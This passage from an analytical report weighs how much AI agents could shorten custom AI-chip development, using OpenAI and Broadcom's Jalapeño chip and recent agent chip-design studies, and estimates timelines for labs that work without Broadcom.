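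A month is a useful saving in a nine-month project, but it explains little of Jalapeño's speed. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months to tape-out as fast, so OpenAI and Broadcom beat even a fast schedule by 9 to 15 months. Brockman was describing one set of improvements, and AI may have saved more time in total. But even if it saved three months, at least two-thirds of the difference has some other cause. Futurum thinks the short schedule depended on assets that few other companies have. In June, OpenAI credited its models with speeding up "parts" of the process, but it also credited Broadcom's expertise and close work between the companies' engineers.

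News reports have sometimes given AI more of the credit. In September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke about Jalapeño at a Goldman Sachs conference. Park, a writer for the news site Forkast, then called it the first confirmed case of a leading AI lab using its own intelligence to "architect" the chip it runs on. Jalapeño is good evidence that AI can speed up a partnership with Broadcom, but much weaker evidence that AI can replace Broadcom, because OpenAI did not try to make the chip without the company.

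AI may have made more difference to the chip's software. OpenAI's models wrote some of the small programs needed to run GPT-OSS, one of its open models, on Jalapeño. These programs were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. That could help any new chip catch up with Nvidia, whose mature software is one of its main advantages. But AI labs already write this software when they work with Broadcom, so having AI write it does little to help them leave Broadcom.

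### What have AI agents designed on their own?

In March 2026 the company Verkor reported that its AI agent had designed a complete processor core in 12 hours without human help. According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the agent started with 219 words of requirements and a simulator that shows how such a processor should behave. It wrote the logic and compared its behaviour with the simulator's. When the two differed, the agent traced the fault and corrected it. One fault made the processor carry out instructions that it should have skipped after a jump in the program. The agent then used open-source software to produce the layout.

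The core was designed to run at 1.48 gigahertz, a little short of the required 1.6, and was about as fast as an Intel laptop processor from 2011. Nobody manufactured it. The agent worked with ASAP7, a research kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but no factory uses for production. Without its caches, the core occupies only 2,809 square micrometres. Jalapeño's main processor is about 285,000 times as large. Much of that processor consists of repeated blocks, but its engineers also had to make the memory, network and packaging work together. Krishna and colleagues say a leading chip normally takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million.

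Later studies come closer to AI processors. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026), researchers at UCLA compared two ways for agents to design chips. In one, agents wrote the logic code directly. In the other, they started with a high-level description, and then refined the logic code that a program generated from it. Across 11 tasks, the second method produced designs that ran 2.6 times as fast, which supports OpenAI's choice of a high-level language. The researchers tested the designs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, and did not produce a new chip.

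*AIChipBench* (2026) asks agents to write and improve the logic of a processor that runs a language model, again on an FPGA. The researchers fix the main structure in advance and keep some tests hidden. One design passed every check the agent could see but failed the hidden tests. The benchmark did not accept another run that had passed 95 of 96 hidden tests when it reached its time limit. An engineer can correct such a fault on an FPGA the same day, but if it reached a manufactured chip, the firm might need a respin.

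SerDes is harder to automate because it depends on analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals and are very sensitive to the position of every wire. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) reports that a general-purpose coding agent took three such circuits from a written specification to a checked layout, using a day or two of computing for each. The three included a clock generator and a converter that turns signals into numbers, both common in fast SerDes. But the layouts were for a 130-nanometre process from around 2001, and the final checks were simulations. Jalapeño uses a 3-nanometre process and sends 200 billion bits per second over each lane.

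The researchers chose the old process partly because they could freely use cloud-based AI agents with it. Foundries keep the details of their newest processes confidential, so an AI lab would need permission before giving them to an agent. A lab that runs its own model on its own computers should get that permission more easily than a company that has to send the files to someone else's computers.

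AI is further from automating physical design and verification. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 physical design tasks and found that they were much better at understanding the work than at doing it with design software. *AgentDV* (2026) describes an agent that writes and runs tests, measures which parts of the design they have covered, and then writes more. The agent focuses on the registers that control a chip, as a first layer of broader automation, and the paper still describes verification as "highly manual".

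Agents also help beginners with simple chips. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), 18 high-school students without experience used an AI assistant to prepare eight small graphics chips for manufacture in 90 minutes. But the students used a ready-made process for tiny 130-nanometre designs, so they avoided nearly all the difficulties Tan described in March.

None of these studies reports a leading-edge chip that an agent designed and a foundry made in volume. They show rapid progress in the stages before tape-out. Each new generation of models could remove some of the weaknesses, but the stages after tape-out depend much less on better models.

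### Which stages would go faster?

| Stage | Likely saving from AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and logic | Large | Agents can write and compare many versions quickly |
| Verification | Large, but risky | Agents can write many tests, but a design can pass them and still be wrong |
| Physical design | Moderate so far | Agents still struggle to use the design software |
| Fabrication | None | The wafers take three to four months to process |
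| First samples | Moderate | AI can help find faults and write software once the chips arrive |
| Respins | About six months for each one avoided | AI can find some faults before tape-out |
| Yield learning | Small | Engineers have to test each change on new wafers |
| Packaging and HBM supply | None directly | Supply depends on factories and earlier reservations |

Krishna and colleagues use Amdahl's law to argue that agents must handle every step up to the finished layout. Under this rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process helps only to the extent that the part contributes to the total time. The rule applies equally to the time after the layout is finished.

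Jalapeño took 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, and OpenAI has scheduled most of its production for about 25 months after that. If AI made all the work before tape-out k times as fast and changed nothing afterwards, the total in months would be:

T = 25 + 16 ÷ k

| Speed of work before tape-out | Months to volume | Volume production if work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Jalapeño | 41 | May 2030 |
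| Twice as fast | 33 | September 2029 |
| Four times as fast | 29 | May 2029 |
| Instant | 25 | January 2029 |

The first row already reflects help from OpenAI's models and from Broadcom. A firm without a partner would probably be slower, so some of the time better AI saved would only offset the lack of a partner.

AI tools could also shorten part of the 25 months. Shan and colleagues count only three months of work on actual chips in the nine months between Jalapeño's tape-out and OpenAI's August results. OpenAI's engineers spent much of the rest waiting for the chips to be made and packaged. That wait would be shorter if ServeTheHome's timeline is right, because it has OpenAI's Codex running on the chip in early 2026. AI models helped OpenAI get the first samples working, and better models could shorten that work for a newcomer.

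Yield learning is harder to speed up. An agent can search test results for patterns and suggest which process step to adjust, but engineers then need new wafers to test the suggestion. At three to four months per batch, they can complete only three or four rounds a year if each round depends on the last. They can run several experiments at once, but that uses more wafers.

Supply could become the main limit once design is faster. Jon Peddie Research already sees hardware supply and data centre operations, not chip design, as the remaining constraints on Jalapeño. Broadcom has reserved scarce parts through 2028, so a lab that finished its design early would have to commit to buying its own parts before it knew whether the chip worked.

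On the September 2026 call, Tan said that about 15,000 Broadcom engineers had been involved in evaluating AI tools. He expects the main gain to come from better engineering, including fewer respins, rather than from a smaller workforce. Avoiding one six-month respin would save more time than doubling the speed of Jalapeño's nine-month design stage, which would save four and a half months.

### Would newcomers gain more than Broadcom?

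The case for newcomers is that AI makes a large workforce less valuable. The 15,000 engineers Tan mentioned would be about four-fifths of Broadcom's research and development staff, and a thousand times the size of Anthropic's chip team. If agents can do most of the routine coding, testing and layout, a lab needs only enough people to direct them and judge the results.

Chip engineers using AI tools still need to be very good. *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026) introduces an interview with Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, by suggesting that AI could make expert teams "dramatically more productive". Anthropic is advertising for engineers who have already shipped chips, which suggests that it also sees a need for experts. A lab that can hire 50 excellent engineers but not 1,000 competent ones would benefit greatly from such a productivity gain, which weakens Tan's argument about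 scarce talent.

Lower staff costs would do little to change a lab's decision, however. In the earlier example of a lab installing 5 gigawatts a year, leaving Broadcom was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a six-month delay by less than about 14 percentage points. If AI halved the lab's $1.5 billion budget for its own chip effort, that limit would rise only to 16 points. To have a larger effect on the decision, AI would have to make the chip more likely to arrive on time.

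Broadcom's main advantage in using AI design tools is its decades of designs, test results and fault records. An agent with access to them could warn an engineer about a problem Broadcom solved years ago. Newcomers have few such records, which is presumably why Anthropic is looking for other companies' design data. If AI makes lessons from past failures easier to find, it could strengthen Foster's argument that established chipmakers learn from them.

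Broadcom may not be free to use all the chip designs it has, though, because customers such as Google would probably object if it used theirs to improve a rival's. Verkor keeps each customer's designs, and its agent's memories of them, separate from other customers'. 金融界 reports that chipmakers worried about leaks often prefer open models on isolated computers to the best models from outside companies. An AI lab can use its strongest internal model on its own chip without this worry. Broadcom can get some of the same benefit when it works with a lab, as it did on Jalapeño.

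Even if Broadcom and a newcomer had equal access to AI, Broadcom's lead would probably narrow, because the newcomer has more mistakes to avoid. Tan says that Broadcom already takes TPUs to production without respins, so it has less to gain from reducing them. In the earlier example, the newcomer had a 50% chance of being six months late and Broadcom had a 20% chance, a difference of 30 percentage points. If AI halved both risks, the difference would fall to 15 points, close to the level at which leaving Broadcom becomes worthwhile.

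The result would be different if the tools depended heavily on past data. If they cut Broadcom's risk from 20% to 5% but the newcomer's only from 50% to 40%, the difference would grow from 30 points to 35, and the lab would have more reason to stay with Broadcom. No published study compares the same tools at an established chipmaker and a newcomer, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth. The public evidence slightly favours newcomers, because general-purpose models have made rapid progress without access to Broadcom's records.

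Even then, a newcomer would need time to learn from real chips. Suppose a lab without a partner makes one trial chip, waits nine months after tape-out for the results, as OpenAI did, and then designs a second chip for volume production. Using Jalapeño's times, with nine months to design the second chip:

16 + 9 + 9 + 25 = 59 months

A lab that started in December 2026 would reach volume production in late 2031. If AI doubled the speed of all the work before each tape-out, the lab would get there in about 47 months, in late 2030. Avoiding a respin of the second chip could bring that forward to the spring of 2030. On these assumptions, AI would cut Tan's "many years" from about five to between three and four, if the lab could also get the wafers, memory and packaging it needed.
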